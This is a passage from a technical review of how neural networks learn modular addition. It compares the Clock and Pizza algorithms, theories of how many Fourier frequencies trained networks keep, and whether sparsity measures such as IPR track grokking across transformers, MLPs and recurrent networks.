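The same pair can have a much larger factor at another frequency. With k = 2, the numbers 0 and 29 are only 6.1° apart, and the factor is 0.999. Since 59 is prime, each frequency has exactly one difference between the inputs, up to sign, for which the factor drops to 0.027, and no two frequencies share that difference. One of the constant-attention networks of Zhong and colleagues had circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the last of which is equivalent to 15. The worst differences for these frequencies are 26, 10 and 2. If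 the three frequencies have equal strength, their factors always add up to at least 0.90, out of a maximum of 3.

The gap between the right answer's logit and that of its closest competitor shows how much this helps:

| Frequencies | Difference a − b | Clock gap | Pizza gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.0057 | 0.00015 |
| 3, 15 and 17 | 26 | 1.06 | 0.074 |

Larger weights would widen any of these gaps, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Clock also benefits greatly from extra frequencies, because at k = 1 the closest wrong answer gets 99.4% of the right answer's score. Pizza has the additional problem of weak pairs, but a network with several frequencies could be using either algorithm.

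Pizza networks have another way of dealing with nearly opposite inputs. Zhong and colleagues noticed that a circle of frequency k often came with a circle of frequency 2k, on which the formerly opposite pairs are close together. The midpoint on the second circle is already at the angle w(a + b), so the network can use it without doubling anything. Its contribution is

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

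When the inputs are nearly opposite on the first circle, w(a − b) is close to half a turn, so −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1. The second circle therefore adds to the right answer's score where the first is weakest. It subtracts from that score when a = b, but the first circle is strongest there. Yip and colleagues found the same correction within individual neurons. In about 84% of the neurons across their networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the strongest. The linear half of the ReLU, which contributes nothing in a single-frequency neuron, passes this second wave to the logits.

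### One family with both patterns

Clock and Pizza logits can come from the same kind of network with the same weight spectrum. To see this, return to Gromov's squaring neurons and tie the two input phases, so that φ1 = φ2 = φ and φ3 = 2φ. The last column of the first table applies. The waves in 2a − c and 2b − c now have phase 0 in every neuron, so they no longer cancel. The average logit contribution per neuron is

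½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)) = cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Pizza formula with a squared cosine in place of its absolute value. Squaring weakens the signal further for pairs where it was already weak. For the pair 0 and 29, with p = 59 and k = 1, only 0.07% of the signal remains.

He and colleagues published this result for networks that apply the same weights to both inputs, which ties the phases automatically. They also calculated the logits when every frequency is present with equal strength and the remaining phases cancel. For a ≠ b, the logits have their highest peak at a + b and false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. The correct peak has the same height for every such pair, because pairs that are weak at one frequency are strong at others and the differences average out over the full set of frequencies.

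The six-neuron example goes from a Clock pattern to a Pizza-like one when φ2 changes from 4φ1 to φ1, with φ3 = 2φ1 and φ1 still at 0°, 60° and so on. The unwanted waves again cancel exactly, and the total becomes 6 cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)). The amplitudes and frequencies of all the weights stay the same.

The change also affects how the logits respond to small movements of the two embeddings. A tied neuron depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, so moving either point has the same effect. Gradient symmetricity, one of the measures Zhong and colleagues use to identify Pizza, is therefore 1. With independent phases, only the product formula for Clock remains after cancellation. The cosine similarity of its two gradients is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

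There is a continuous range of solutions between these two. Suppose the differences φ1 − φ2 are spread symmetrically around zero, the other unwanted waves still cancel, and ρ is the average of cos(φ1 − φ2). The logit per neuron is then

½(1 + ρ cos(w(a − b))) cos(w(a + b − c)).

Tied phases give ρ = 1 and independent phases give ρ = 0. Within this family, ρ would be a natural order parameter for the change of algorithm, but it measures how well the phases agree, not how many frequencies contain the Fourier power. The formula allows every value of ρ, so a sharp transition between the algorithms would have to come from training.

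ReLU networks have the same two extremes. The input to a neuron with phases φ1 and φ2 is

2 cos(w(a − b)/2 + (φ1 − φ2)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + (φ1 + φ2)/2).

The phase difference φ1 − φ2 therefore determines which value of a − b gives the neuron its weakest input. When the phases are tied, all neurons of the same frequency are weak for the same pairs, but when they are independent, the weak pairs differ from neuron to neuron and the factor averages out. Gromov had only tested ReLU numerically, but Wang and colleagues proved that with independent random phases the average logit per neuron is 4/(3π²) cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock pattern. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also proved, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the neurons' inputs trace out a disc when the phases are tied and a torus when they are independent.

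Sparsity measures on the weights can't distinguish the two extremes. Each list of weights is a pure cosine with the same frequency and amplitude before and after the change, so the key-frequency count, the top-m share, the Gini coefficient and the IPR stay the same, both for single neurons and for the whole layer. The exception is the IPR of the two input lists joined end to end, which depends on the input phases.

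Weight sparsity can also depend on the shape of the wave that the weights follow. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes hand-built networks for p = 97 with random phases. Cosine input weights gave higher accuracy than square waves with squaring neurons, but square waves did better with ReLU neurons and were also closer to the weights of a trained network. A square wave contains odd multiples of its main frequency, so its IPR is about 0.67, compared with 1 for a cosine. A lower IPR in such a network would therefore not indicate a switch between Clock and Pizza.

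### The joint spectrum of the logits

The logits contain information about the phases because they add up all the neurons after interference. They form a table indexed by a, b and c, which a three-dimensional Fourier transform splits into waves. The shares and participation ratios below are calculations from the formulas, not published measurements on trained networks.

For Clock, each frequency gives a single wave, in a + b − c. For Pizza, we first write the absolute value as a sum of waves:

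|cos u| = 2/π + (4/(3π)) cos 2u − (4/(15π)) cos 4u + …

Here u = w(a − b)/2. Multiplying the series by cos(w(a + b − c)) turns its constant term into the main wave, with amplitude 2/π, and splits the next term into two waves of equal amplitude, in 2a − c and 2b − c. These first sidebands are the same two waves that stop cancelling in Gromov's solution when the phases are tied.

The average of cos² u is ½, so the main wave's share of the logits' power is (2/π)² divided by ½, or 8/π² ≈ 0.81. The first sidebands together have 0.18, and all the remaining waves together have less than 0.01. The same calculation for the squared cosine gives exactly 2/3 for the main wave and 1/6 for each sideband.

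| Logit pattern | Main wave's share | First sidebands' share | Participation ratio per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pizza, absolute value | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.49 |
| Tied squaring neurons | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 |

For the squaring family with intermediate phases, the main share is 1/(1 + ρ²/2), which falls smoothly from 1 to 2/3 as ρ rises from 0 to 1.

The participation ratio of all the logits is hard to interpret by itself, because it also depends on the number of key frequencies. For example, four equally strong Pizza frequencies give a ratio of 5.9 waves, and six Clock frequencies give 6. To separate the algorithms, one has to either divide the ratio by the number of key frequencies or use the main wave's share, which doesn't depend on that number.

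*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a closely related measure, the Fourier fraction, as the share of the hidden neurons' variation over the table that depends only on a + b. It would give the main wave's share if it were applied to the logits instead. For hidden squaring neurons, it is the same whether the phases are tied or independent. The wave in a + b has 40% of each neuron's non-constant power in both cases, because changing the phases shifts the waves without altering their amplitudes. The difference between tied and independent phases appears only when the output weights combine the neurons.

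The squared correlation between the Clock and Pizza logits at a given frequency is also 0.81, so either formula should explain about 81% of the variance in the other. This prediction can be roughly compared with results from Yip and colleagues, who isolated the part of their network's logits that came from the absolute-value half of the ReLU. The Pizza formula explained 99% of that part's variance and the Clock formula explained 85%, slightly more than the predicted 81%.

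The order was reversed for the complete logits of the same network, where the Clock formula explained 98% and the Pizza formula 86%. The reversal comes from the doubled frequencies, which contribute −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), equal to the two first sidebands with the opposite sign. If this contribution has a strength of 4/(3π), or about 0.42, relative to the Pizza logit, it cancels those sidebands completely and raises the main wave's share to 0.99. A network that averages its inputs could then be mistaken for a Clock if it were judged only by its logit spectrum. The doubled frequencies would be only faintly visible in the neurons' input spectra. In most neurons of this network, the strongest frequency accounted for over 96% of the variance in the input to the ReLU, which corresponds to an IPR of at least 0.92.

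## Theories of how many frequencies a trained network keeps

A network can add modulo p using one frequency, a handful or all (p − 1)/2 of them. The number of frequencies largely determines layer-level sparsity but makes little difference to neuron-level sparsity, because each neuron's weights can form a wave of a single frequency in every case. Some theories of training predict that the network will use every frequency, while another estimates that a number growing like log p is enough.

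### The largest margin

A network's margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one, on the pair of inputs where that gap is smallest. Doubling every weight in a network of squaring neurons multiplies its logits by eight, so margins are only comparable between networks with the same weight norm. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives which networks have the largest margin for a given norm. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which converts the logits into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right answer. With very weak weight decay, the networks that minimise this loss come close to the largest possible margin.

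The theorem applies to networks of Gromov's type, with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons and no biases, trained on the full table. A network's size is its L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean norms of each neuron's weights. In any network with the largest margin, each active neuron's three weight vectors have equal amplitudes and each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has at least one neuron, in addition to the single-frequency neurons and phase condition described earlier. The largest margin is √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

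The proof replaces the worst case with an average. The average gap between the right logit and the wrong ones, over all pairs and all wrong answers, can't be smaller than the margin. It is also easier to work with, because each neuron makes a separate contribution, proportional to

sum over j ≠ 0 of û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of the neuron's weights for the first input, the second input and the output. Each term multiplies three amplitudes at the same frequency, but the limit on the neuron's size applies to the sum of their squares. A frequency with a share q of the neuron's power can therefore contribute at most an amount proportional to q^(3/2). Two frequencies with half the power each contribute 2 × 0.5^(3/2), or 0.71 of what a single frequency would, so the best neurons have only one.

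In a network whose margin equals the best possible average margin, all the wrong answers to a given question must have the same logit. The logits then form a spike at the right answer on a flat background. A spike has equal power at every frequency, and each neuron contributes only at its own frequency, so the population must include neurons at every frequency.

This condition also rules out the Pizza-like solution with tied phases, whose false peaks at 2a and 2b halve the margin without changing the size of the weights. A network with separate weights for its two inputs can therefore reach the largest margin only by producing Clock logits.

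The unusual L2,3 norm is important to the result. One squaring neuron of length 2 can produce as much output as eight neurons of length 1. Ordinary weight decay penalises squared length, so the penalty is 4 for the single neuron and 8 for the eight, which favours a few large neurons and perhaps few frequencies. Under the L2,3 norm the penalty is 8 either way, so the network can spread over many neurons without increasing it. The output of a ReLU neuron only quadruples when its weights double, so for ReLU networks ordinary weight decay already favours neither few neurons nor many.

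Morwani and colleagues trained networks of 500 neurons on addition modulo 71. With squaring neurons and the L2,3 penalty, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, each neuron's strongest frequency had about 90% of the power. In both cases the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies.

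They also constructed a network with no Fourier sparsity that computes the whole addition table correctly. It has two neurons for each pair of inputs, 2p² in total, and each list of weights has a single non-zero entry, so its spectrum is flat. Under the L2,3 norm, the network's margin at p = 71 is only about a sixth of the maximum. Correctness therefore doesn't require sparse spectra, which result from how training selects among correct networks.

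### Competition inside each neuron

The margin theorem describes a possible end point of training. He et al. studied how a network might reach it, using squaring neurons that apply the same weights to both inputs and start with very small weights. At first, such a network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p, so the cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus the average gap from the margin proof. Each neuron contributes to this average separately, so the neurons don't yet influence one another. Frequencies within a neuron don't interact either, because their waves are orthogonal.

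Each frequency in each neuron therefore follows its own small system of equations. Let α be the amplitude of its wave in the input weights, β its amplitude in the output weights, and D the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. Under gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent,

dα/dt ≈ 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p α² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p (4β − α²/β) sin D.

When α and β start equal, the third equation pulls D towards zero, where the output phase is twice the input phase. The first two make the amplitudes grow faster as D shrinks and as the amplitudes increase, so a small early lead becomes a large one. Suppose two frequencies already have D = 0 and α = √2 β, a ratio that the equations preserve. Then dβ/dt = 2pβ². If β starts 10% larger for one frequency than for the other, the larger β grows 100-fold in the time the smaller grows 10-fold.

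He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. They proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest phase mismatch will dominate with high probability. This takes time at most roughly proportional to log p / p, and takes longer when the starting weights are smaller.

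Each neuron's lottery is separate, so a large population of neurons should cover all the frequencies. The p = 23 network described earlier did cover them all, with 512 ReLU neurons, or about 47 per frequency. If the winners were independent and equally likely, the chance of a missing frequency in that network would be below 10⁻²⁰. With 512 neurons and the 56 frequencies of p = 113, it would be about 0.5%. Independent lotteries therefore can't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which also had 512 neurons, relied on only five frequencies.

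For a fixed number of neurons, covering every frequency also gives a lower loss than covering only a few. He et al. set the weights of 128 neurons by hand, kept their amplitudes fixed and varied how many frequencies the neurons covered. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the full set.

To study grokking, they held back a quarter of the table for testing, added strong weight decay and tracked the mean IPR of the neurons' input and output weights. They divide training into three stages:

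- **Memorisation.** The IPR rises considerably, and neurons begin to show one dominant frequency with noise at the others. Test accuracy reaches about 70%, but only because the network treats (a, b) and (b, a) identically and about 72% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. It fails on the test pairs that have no such mirror image.
- **Fast generalisation.** Until about step 10,000, the weights keep growing while weight decay removes the losing frequencies. The test loss drops sharply.
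- **Slow cleanup.** The training loss is now close to zero, so weight decay dominates. The weights shrink and test accuracy creeps towards 100%.

Much of the increase in IPR happens while the network is still memorising, because the competition has already started to concentrate each neuron's spectrum. A rising IPR is therefore weak evidence that generalisation has begun.

### Deriving the waves from the data

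He and colleagues assume that Fourier waves are the right components to follow. Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the training data, using "probability signatures". For a fixed first input a, a signature lists how often each combination of second input and answer occurs. In the full addition table, the answer is always the second input shifted by a, so the signature is a constant multiple of the matrix that shifts every residue by a. The Fourier waves are eigenvectors of all these shift matrices, meaning that a shift only multiplies each wave by a constant. The signatures determine the main part of the gradient when the weights are small, so the frequencies evolve separately.

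Their equations also include weight decay. If a frequency has aligned phases and the same amplitude x in all three of a neuron's lists of weights, they reduce to

dx/dt = Cx² − λx,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C depends on the data. The frequency grows only if x starts above λ/C. A neuron with no frequency above this threshold fades away, and otherwise the first frequency to take off becomes dominant.

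Wang and colleagues tested this in networks whose training data had 10% random labels. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had sparse spectra. Without weight decay, the networks memorised all the training data but failed on the test pairs, and with too much, training didn't converge. Weight decay could also lower the number of frequencies in a layer through this threshold, since a frequency disappears if none of its neurons survive.

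### Learning frequencies one after another

In the lottery, neurons settle on their frequencies simultaneously and independently. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the frequencies learned earlier affect those learned later. Training also starts from very small weights, and each neuron is either active or dormant, meaning too small to affect the output. While the loss is on a plateau, each dormant neuron's weights change so that its output correlates better with the network's remaining error. The first dormant neuron to grow large enough becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the loss together until it levels off, which changes the remaining error, and the cycle repeats.

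This theory predicts that squaring networks learning modular addition acquire Fourier features in order, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. If all the coefficients are equal, as they are for one-hot lists, the theory gives no order for the frequencies, so the order must depend on the random starting weights. Once the network has fully fitted a frequency, that frequency is no longer part of the error. Dormant neurons can't reduce the error by adopting it, so the neurons that activate later learn the missing frequencies instead.

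The pooled spectrum of the active neurons should then broaden as the network improves, whereas the spectrum usually narrows during grokking. The difference may come from the starting weights, which are close to zero in this theory. Kunin and colleagues prove that their description becomes exact in the small-weight limit for one simple type of linear network, but there is no general proof yet.

### Why a few frequencies can be enough

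McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, asked how many frequencies a network needs for a reasonable margin. They model the logit of answer c as a sum of m Clock terms,

h(c) = sum over the m frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

with each frequency drawn at random. All m cosines equal 1 at the right answer. At a wrong answer, each random frequency gives a cosine of what is effectively a random angle, so the total comes close to m only if nearly all the cosines happen to be close to 1. The probability of this falls exponentially as m increases. There are only p − 1 wrong answers, so m needs to grow only like log p to make it unlikely that any of them comes close.

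More precisely, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The table shows the smallest m that satisfies this condition for δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

| Modulus p | Frequencies sufficient | Frequencies available |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5 | 29 |
| 113 | 6 | 56 |
| 1,009 | 7 | 504 |
| 10,007 | 9 | 5,003 |

These numbers are close to what transformers use in practice. They are sufficient but not necessary, since a smaller set of well-chosen frequencies could be enough. McCracken and colleagues note that a single frequency can work but gives a poor margin, and that trained networks rarely end up with only one.

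They also counted frequencies in networks trained with many different moduli, prime and composite. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well for transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention and fully connected networks. The theorem uses only Clock logits, without Pizza's extra factor, but the experiments include the constant-attention setting associated with Pizza. If the count follows the same type of curve in both settings, it is unlikely to be a good order parameter for the change from one algorithm to the other.

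The logarithmic estimate doesn't contradict the margin theorem. The margin increases as the network adds frequencies, up to the full set, but the estimate shows that a network can separate the answers well with only logarithmically many. Training doesn't always stop there. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use about half as many frequencies as there are residues, which is all the distinct frequencies, and that the number drops sharply with either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer.

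### Loss function and architecture

The choice of loss could also affect the count. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, compared squared error with cross-entropy. Under squared error, the network has to reproduce a one-hot target, whose power is spread equally over all p Fourier components. Each frequency accounts for two components, so with p = 97, dropping one frequency from a perfect output changes it by √(2/97), or about 14%. A network that kept only the constant term and five frequencies would reproduce 11 of the 97 components and miss 89% of the target's power, even if the right answer always had the highest score.

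Cross-entropy doesn't set target values for the logits. A prediction is correct if the right answer has the largest logit, and the network can then lower its loss further by scaling up all its logits. A network with only a few frequencies can therefore reach a very low loss. But larger margins also lower cross-entropy, which is why the margin theorem applies to it, so cross-entropy alone doesn't favour a small number of frequencies. The networks in the table below all learned addition with a prime modulus.

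| Work | Network | Loss | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, one-hot inputs | Cross-entropy | All 35 |
| He and colleagues | One hidden layer, one-hot inputs | Cross-entropy | All 11 |
| Mehendale and Chopra | One hidden layer, one-hot inputs | Squared error | About 45 of 48 |
| Mehendale and Chopra | One-layer transformer | Cross-entropy | About 4 of 48 |

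The last two counts use different cut-offs, 99% of the power for the one-hidden-layer network and 90% for the transformer, but this can't account for a tenfold difference.

Mehendale and Chopra attribute most of the difference to architecture. They also trained the one-hidden-layer network with cross-entropy and measured how many independent directions in its first-layer weights were needed to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. At the end of training, it needed 70 to 81 of 128 directions, compared with 122 to 127 under squared error. Changing the loss therefore reduced the number, but not to the 8 to 13 directions that the transformer needed in each of its main weight matrices.

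In a transformer, every hidden neuron receives its input through the same embedding, where each frequency takes up two directions, a cosine and a sine. This explains how an embedding with few frequencies restricts the whole network, but not why the embedding ends up with few. Sharing the embedding may mean that chance selects frequencies once for the whole network instead of separately for each neuron. A frequency that gets ahead in the embedding becomes stronger in every neuron's input, which would help it in all of them.

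### The order parameter in a first-order theory

Rubin and colleagues don't follow weights through time but calculate the noisy equilibrium described earlier. For each frequency k, they use two order parameters per neuron. Φ is the power at that frequency in the weights for the first input, and Ψ is the corresponding power for the second. Apart from an overall factor, each frequency adds the following to a neuron's cost, and states with lower cost are more probable:

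½(Φ + Ψ) − cΦΨ + (γ/6)(Φ³ + Ψ³).

The first term is ordinary weight decay. The second is the benefit from fitting the data, which requires waves of the same frequency in both lists of weights. Its coefficient c increases as the noise falls and decreases as the network reduces its error. The last term is the added special weight decay, with strength γ.

In the stable states Φ = Ψ, so the cost function simplifies to Φ − cΦ² + (γ/3)Φ³. Close to zero, the first term is the largest, so Φ = 0 is always stable. When c reaches 2√(γ/3), the function has the same value at a second state, Φ = √(3/γ), as at Φ = 0. A neuron can then be in either state but not in between, which makes the transition first-order. In a calculation with p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the two states coexist as the noise variance falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the network's error drops by 30% over that range. At lower noise,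 nearly all the probability is in the state with waves.

These order parameters measure the power at a frequency, not how concentrated the spectrum is. The special weight decay keeps the frequencies independent, so the calculation allows one neuron to carry several. The theory also gives no reason for the layer to keep only a few frequencies. When p is prime, multiplying all the residues by the same non-zero number rearranges the frequencies without changing the task, so they all have the same transition point.

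Neither Φ nor Ψ contains a phase, so they also don't depend on whether the network uses Clock or the Pizza-like solution. Rubin and colleagues average over the output weights, which removes the condition φ1 + φ2 = φ3 and leaves both input phases free. The two phases vary independently at equilibrium, so a wide network will have an average cos(φ1 − φ2) close to zero and therefore Clock-like logits on the generalising side of the transition. The theory has a transition where waves appear but no transition between Clock and Pizza.

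## Sparsity measured while networks train

The theory of Rubin and colleagues predicts that each neuron's waves appear in a jump, whereas the lottery mechanism predicts that they grow steadily. Curves recorded during training can help decide between the two. An order parameter for grokking should rise when a network groks, stay low in networks that never generalise, and have a final value that means the same thing in different networks.

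### The first progress measures

Nanda and colleagues built two measures from their key frequencies. To get the restricted loss, they keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the logits and compute the loss. This loss is low only if those waves are enough to solve the task. To get the excluded loss, they remove only those waves and compute the loss on the training pairs. This loss is low while memorised answers are enough, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the waves. Both measures can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network.

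Mehendale and Chopra recomputed both losses in 29 one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97, and aligned the runs at the step where each first reached 95% test accuracy. Over the preceding 3,000 steps, the average restricted loss fell from 2.09 to 0.12 and the average excluded loss rose from 4.8 to 16.2. Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of about 4.6, so even at the start of this period the transformers did no better than this on their training pairs without the key waves. Both average curves change gradually, partly because the halfway points of individual runs varied with a standard deviation of about 650 steps, so averaging blurs any sharper change within a run.

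The mean IPR can be computed without a list of key frequencies. Gromov tracked it in the one-hidden-layer network, and Doshi and colleagues did the same for p = 97. In their runs, test accuracy jumped, but the mean IPR rose steadily throughout training.

A steady mean could hide abrupt changes in single neurons if they happen at different times. Doshi and colleagues found some evidence for distinct kinds of neuron when they trained a network on half of the table, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without regularisation, the network fitted the wrong labels and still answered nearly all the test pairs correctly. Its neurons fell into two groups, one with low IPRs and one with high. Deleting neurons starting with the lowest IPR reduced accuracy on the mislabelled pairs but left test accuracy high. Deleting them starting with the highest IPR did the reverse.

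This is good evidence that the IPR separates memorising neurons from generalising ones within a network. The two groups resemble the coexisting neurons in the first-order theory. However, wrong labels could produce two groups without a phase transition, because the network needs some memorising neurons to fit those labels.

The same experiments showed a weakness of the unweighted mean IPR. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor. Networks with and without it had similar IPR distributions, but the learned factors were small for low-IPR neurons and large for high-IPR ones. This weighting pushed the network towards the correct rule but had hardly any effect on the mean IPR.

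Furuta and colleagues tracked their Fourier Frequency Density in one-layer transformers for p = 97, averaging over three seeds. The embedding's density fell for addition and subtraction as test accuracy improved, so these networks came to rely on fewer frequencies. It stayed at its maximum of 1.0 for multiplication, although those networks also generalised.

The reason is that the waves suited to multiplication differ from those suited to addition. Every non-zero residue modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 5, the successive powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 2 × 4 = 3 can be written as 2¹ × 2² = 2³. Multiplying residues means adding exponents, so the useful waves run over the residues in order of exponent, here 1, 2, 4, 3. When we put the residues back into their usual order, the cosine and sine versions of such a wave together have equal power at every frequency except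 the constant. An embedding that is perfectly regular for multiplication can therefore look as unstructured as possible. Mehendale and Chopra avoid this by sorting the residues by exponent before they apply the transform.

Furuta and colleagues added a second measure for such cases, the Fourier Coefficient Ratio. It divides the smaller of the cosine and sine parts by the larger at each frequency, then averages over frequencies. The ratio fell for multiplication and stayed high for addition. They also trained a network on a² + ab + b², but it failed to generalise, and the density again did not change. A flat density curve can thus mean either that the network has not found the rule or that the rule's waves follow a different ordering of the numbers.

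### How sharply the measures change

The steepest reported rise in sparsity comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a 48-layer transformer on half the table with five seeds. Their main curves are for subtraction modulo 97. At step 1,000, when the network had memorised its training data, the Gini coefficient and the IPR of the embedding were low. Both climbed steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then stayed high.

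Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement with weight decay of 0, 0.1 and 1 to test whether high sparsity is just a side effect of weight decay, which shrinks unneeded weights. The Gini coefficient rose sharply in all three settings, so weight decay can't be the only cause. Stronger weight decay did produce higher values, so no single cut-off will separate memorising from generalising networks across settings.

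Another baseline was a network with fixed, randomly chosen Fourier features. The trained embedding's Gini coefficient was more than three times as high. Training therefore selects a few frequencies instead of keeping a random collection, although this comparison doesn't test whether the selection requires generalisation.

The rise also appeared for p = 53, 97 and 113, and came later for larger p. A true transition should become sharper as p grows, so these three moduli could have provided a first test for one. Zhang and colleagues report the delay but not the sharpness, and say they use "phase transition" only to describe abrupt changes. A steep rise somewhere within 9,000 steps could equally be a jump or a fast smooth change.

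Manning-Coe and colleagues found a more gradual pattern in a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 70% of the table for p = 113. They multiplied all the starting weights by a common factor and kept the data, architecture and regularisation the same. Large factors led to grokking, while small ones led to steady learning, in which test accuracy rises without a long delay.

In the grokking runs, the mean IPR rose throughout the plateau in test accuracy. In both kinds of run, it kept rising well after accuracy and loss had levelled off. He et al. also saw much of the rise while their network was still memorising. In these one-hidden-layer networks, the IPR therefore has no clear break when test accuracy jumps. It behaves more like a measure of how far the competition between frequencies has progressed within each neuron.

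### The values at the end of training

The trained networks of Manning-Coe and colleagues had a mean IPR of 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. Both are near 1/2, the value for a pure wave when k and −k count separately. Under that convention, only a Fourier coefficient without a partner, such as the constant term, can push a neuron above 1/2. The mean of 0.53 therefore suggests that some neurons had a large constant part, and it doesn't imply cleaner waves.

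The gap between 0.43 and 0.53 also depended on the training setup. The main runs used batches of 64 training pairs, but with batches of 200, Manning-Coe and colleagues found no significant difference in IPR between grokking and steady learning.

A further experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that generalisation requires a high mean IPR. With ten times as much weight decay and small starting weights, the mean IPR ended up almost ten times lower. Yet removing 95% of the network's weights lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that the Fourier representation was breaking down, and note that 30% more weight decay prevented learning altogether. But if so few weights matter, most neurons may be nearly dead, and an unweighted mean counts their leftover noise as much as the signal from active neurons. Weighting each neuron's IPR by its power would show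 whether the active neurons have also lost their periodic structure.

Final sparsity values at the layer level differ even more, mainly between architectures. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compares the embeddings of a one-layer transformer and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have fully connected layers and no attention. All three had learned addition modulo 97.

| Network | Five strongest frequencies | Their share of power | Steps between fitting the training data and generalising |
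|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 | 98.5% | 12,000 |
| MLP with GELU | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 | 74.7% | 26,000 |
| MLP with ReLU | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 | 75.6% | 80,000 |

(GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.) All three shares are far above what is expected for a large random embedding, which is a little over 10%. The two MLPs ended with almost the same share although one took three times as long to generalise, so a longer delay did not go with a sparser solution here.

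It is premature to attribute the transformer's higher share to attention, as the study does, because each figure comes from a single seed and the networks had different optimisers and very different weight decay. The transformer used AdamW with weight decay 5.0, while the GELU network used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and weight decay 0.001. One of the transformer's five "frequencies" is frequency 0, the constant term, so its 98.5% covers four waves and a constant, whereas each MLP's share covers five waves.

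Mehendale and Chopra's frequency counts give a better-supported comparison, and the gap remains when both architectures have the same cut-off, 90% of the power. The 14 transformers that grokked needed an average of 4.2 frequencies to reach it, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The 15 one-hidden-layer MLPs with squaring neurons needed an average of 33.7. An untrained layer with a nearly flat spectrum would need a little over 40. At the layer level, a fully generalising MLP is therefore much closer to an untrained one than to a transformer, even though its individual neurons have become periodic.

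Recurrent networks, like the transformer, use few frequencies. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a network that reads a, b and an equals sign in sequence and updates a hidden state of 256 numbers at each step. With p = 113 and 30% of the table as training data, it used six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. The same six dominated the embedding, the hidden states and the output weights. Other runs, with up to 70% of the table, used six to eight.

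A network can therefore use few frequencies without attention. The recurrent network and the transformers share one relevant feature, a trainable embedding. McCracken and colleagues found that adding an embedding sharply reduced the number of frequencies. But the MLPs in the table above also have trainable embeddings, and their spectra are less concentrated, so an embedding alone doesn't determine the final sparsity.

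Rangamani also removed frequencies from the output weights. Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When he removed them cumulatively, accuracy was still 100% with four left, then fell to 87.3% with three, 28.3% with two and 6.2% with one. The trained network thus had more frequencies than it needed to answer correctly, which fits the earlier argument that extra frequencies widen the margin.

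### Networks that never generalise

Most of these studies follow networks that eventually learn the rule. A measure can rise in all of them just because it rises whenever a network trains. To rule this out, researchers need negative controls, meaning networks that train in the same way but never learn the rule.

Mehendale and Chopra used two kinds of networks that did not generalise. The first were five MLPs trained on randomly permuted labels, which reached 90% training accuracy even though there was no rule to learn. The second were seven transformers trained on correct labels, which had memorised their training data but not generalised when training stopped at step 25,000. Three of these had weight decay of 0.1, three had 0.3, and one had the usual 1.0 but an unlucky random seed.

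For each run, they recorded the Fourier IPR during an initial window of 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 steps. They looked for the first later step at which the IPR exceeded the window's mean by three standard deviations. They computed the IPR from the weights for the first input only in the MLPs, and from the embedding in the transformers.

For every window the researchers chose, the IPR crossed the threshold in all five random-label MLPs and all seven failed transformers. It also crossed in the MLPs that grokked, but almost always at the first recorded step after whichever window they used. The crossing time therefore depended on where the window ended, as expected of a quantity that drifts upwards from the start of training.

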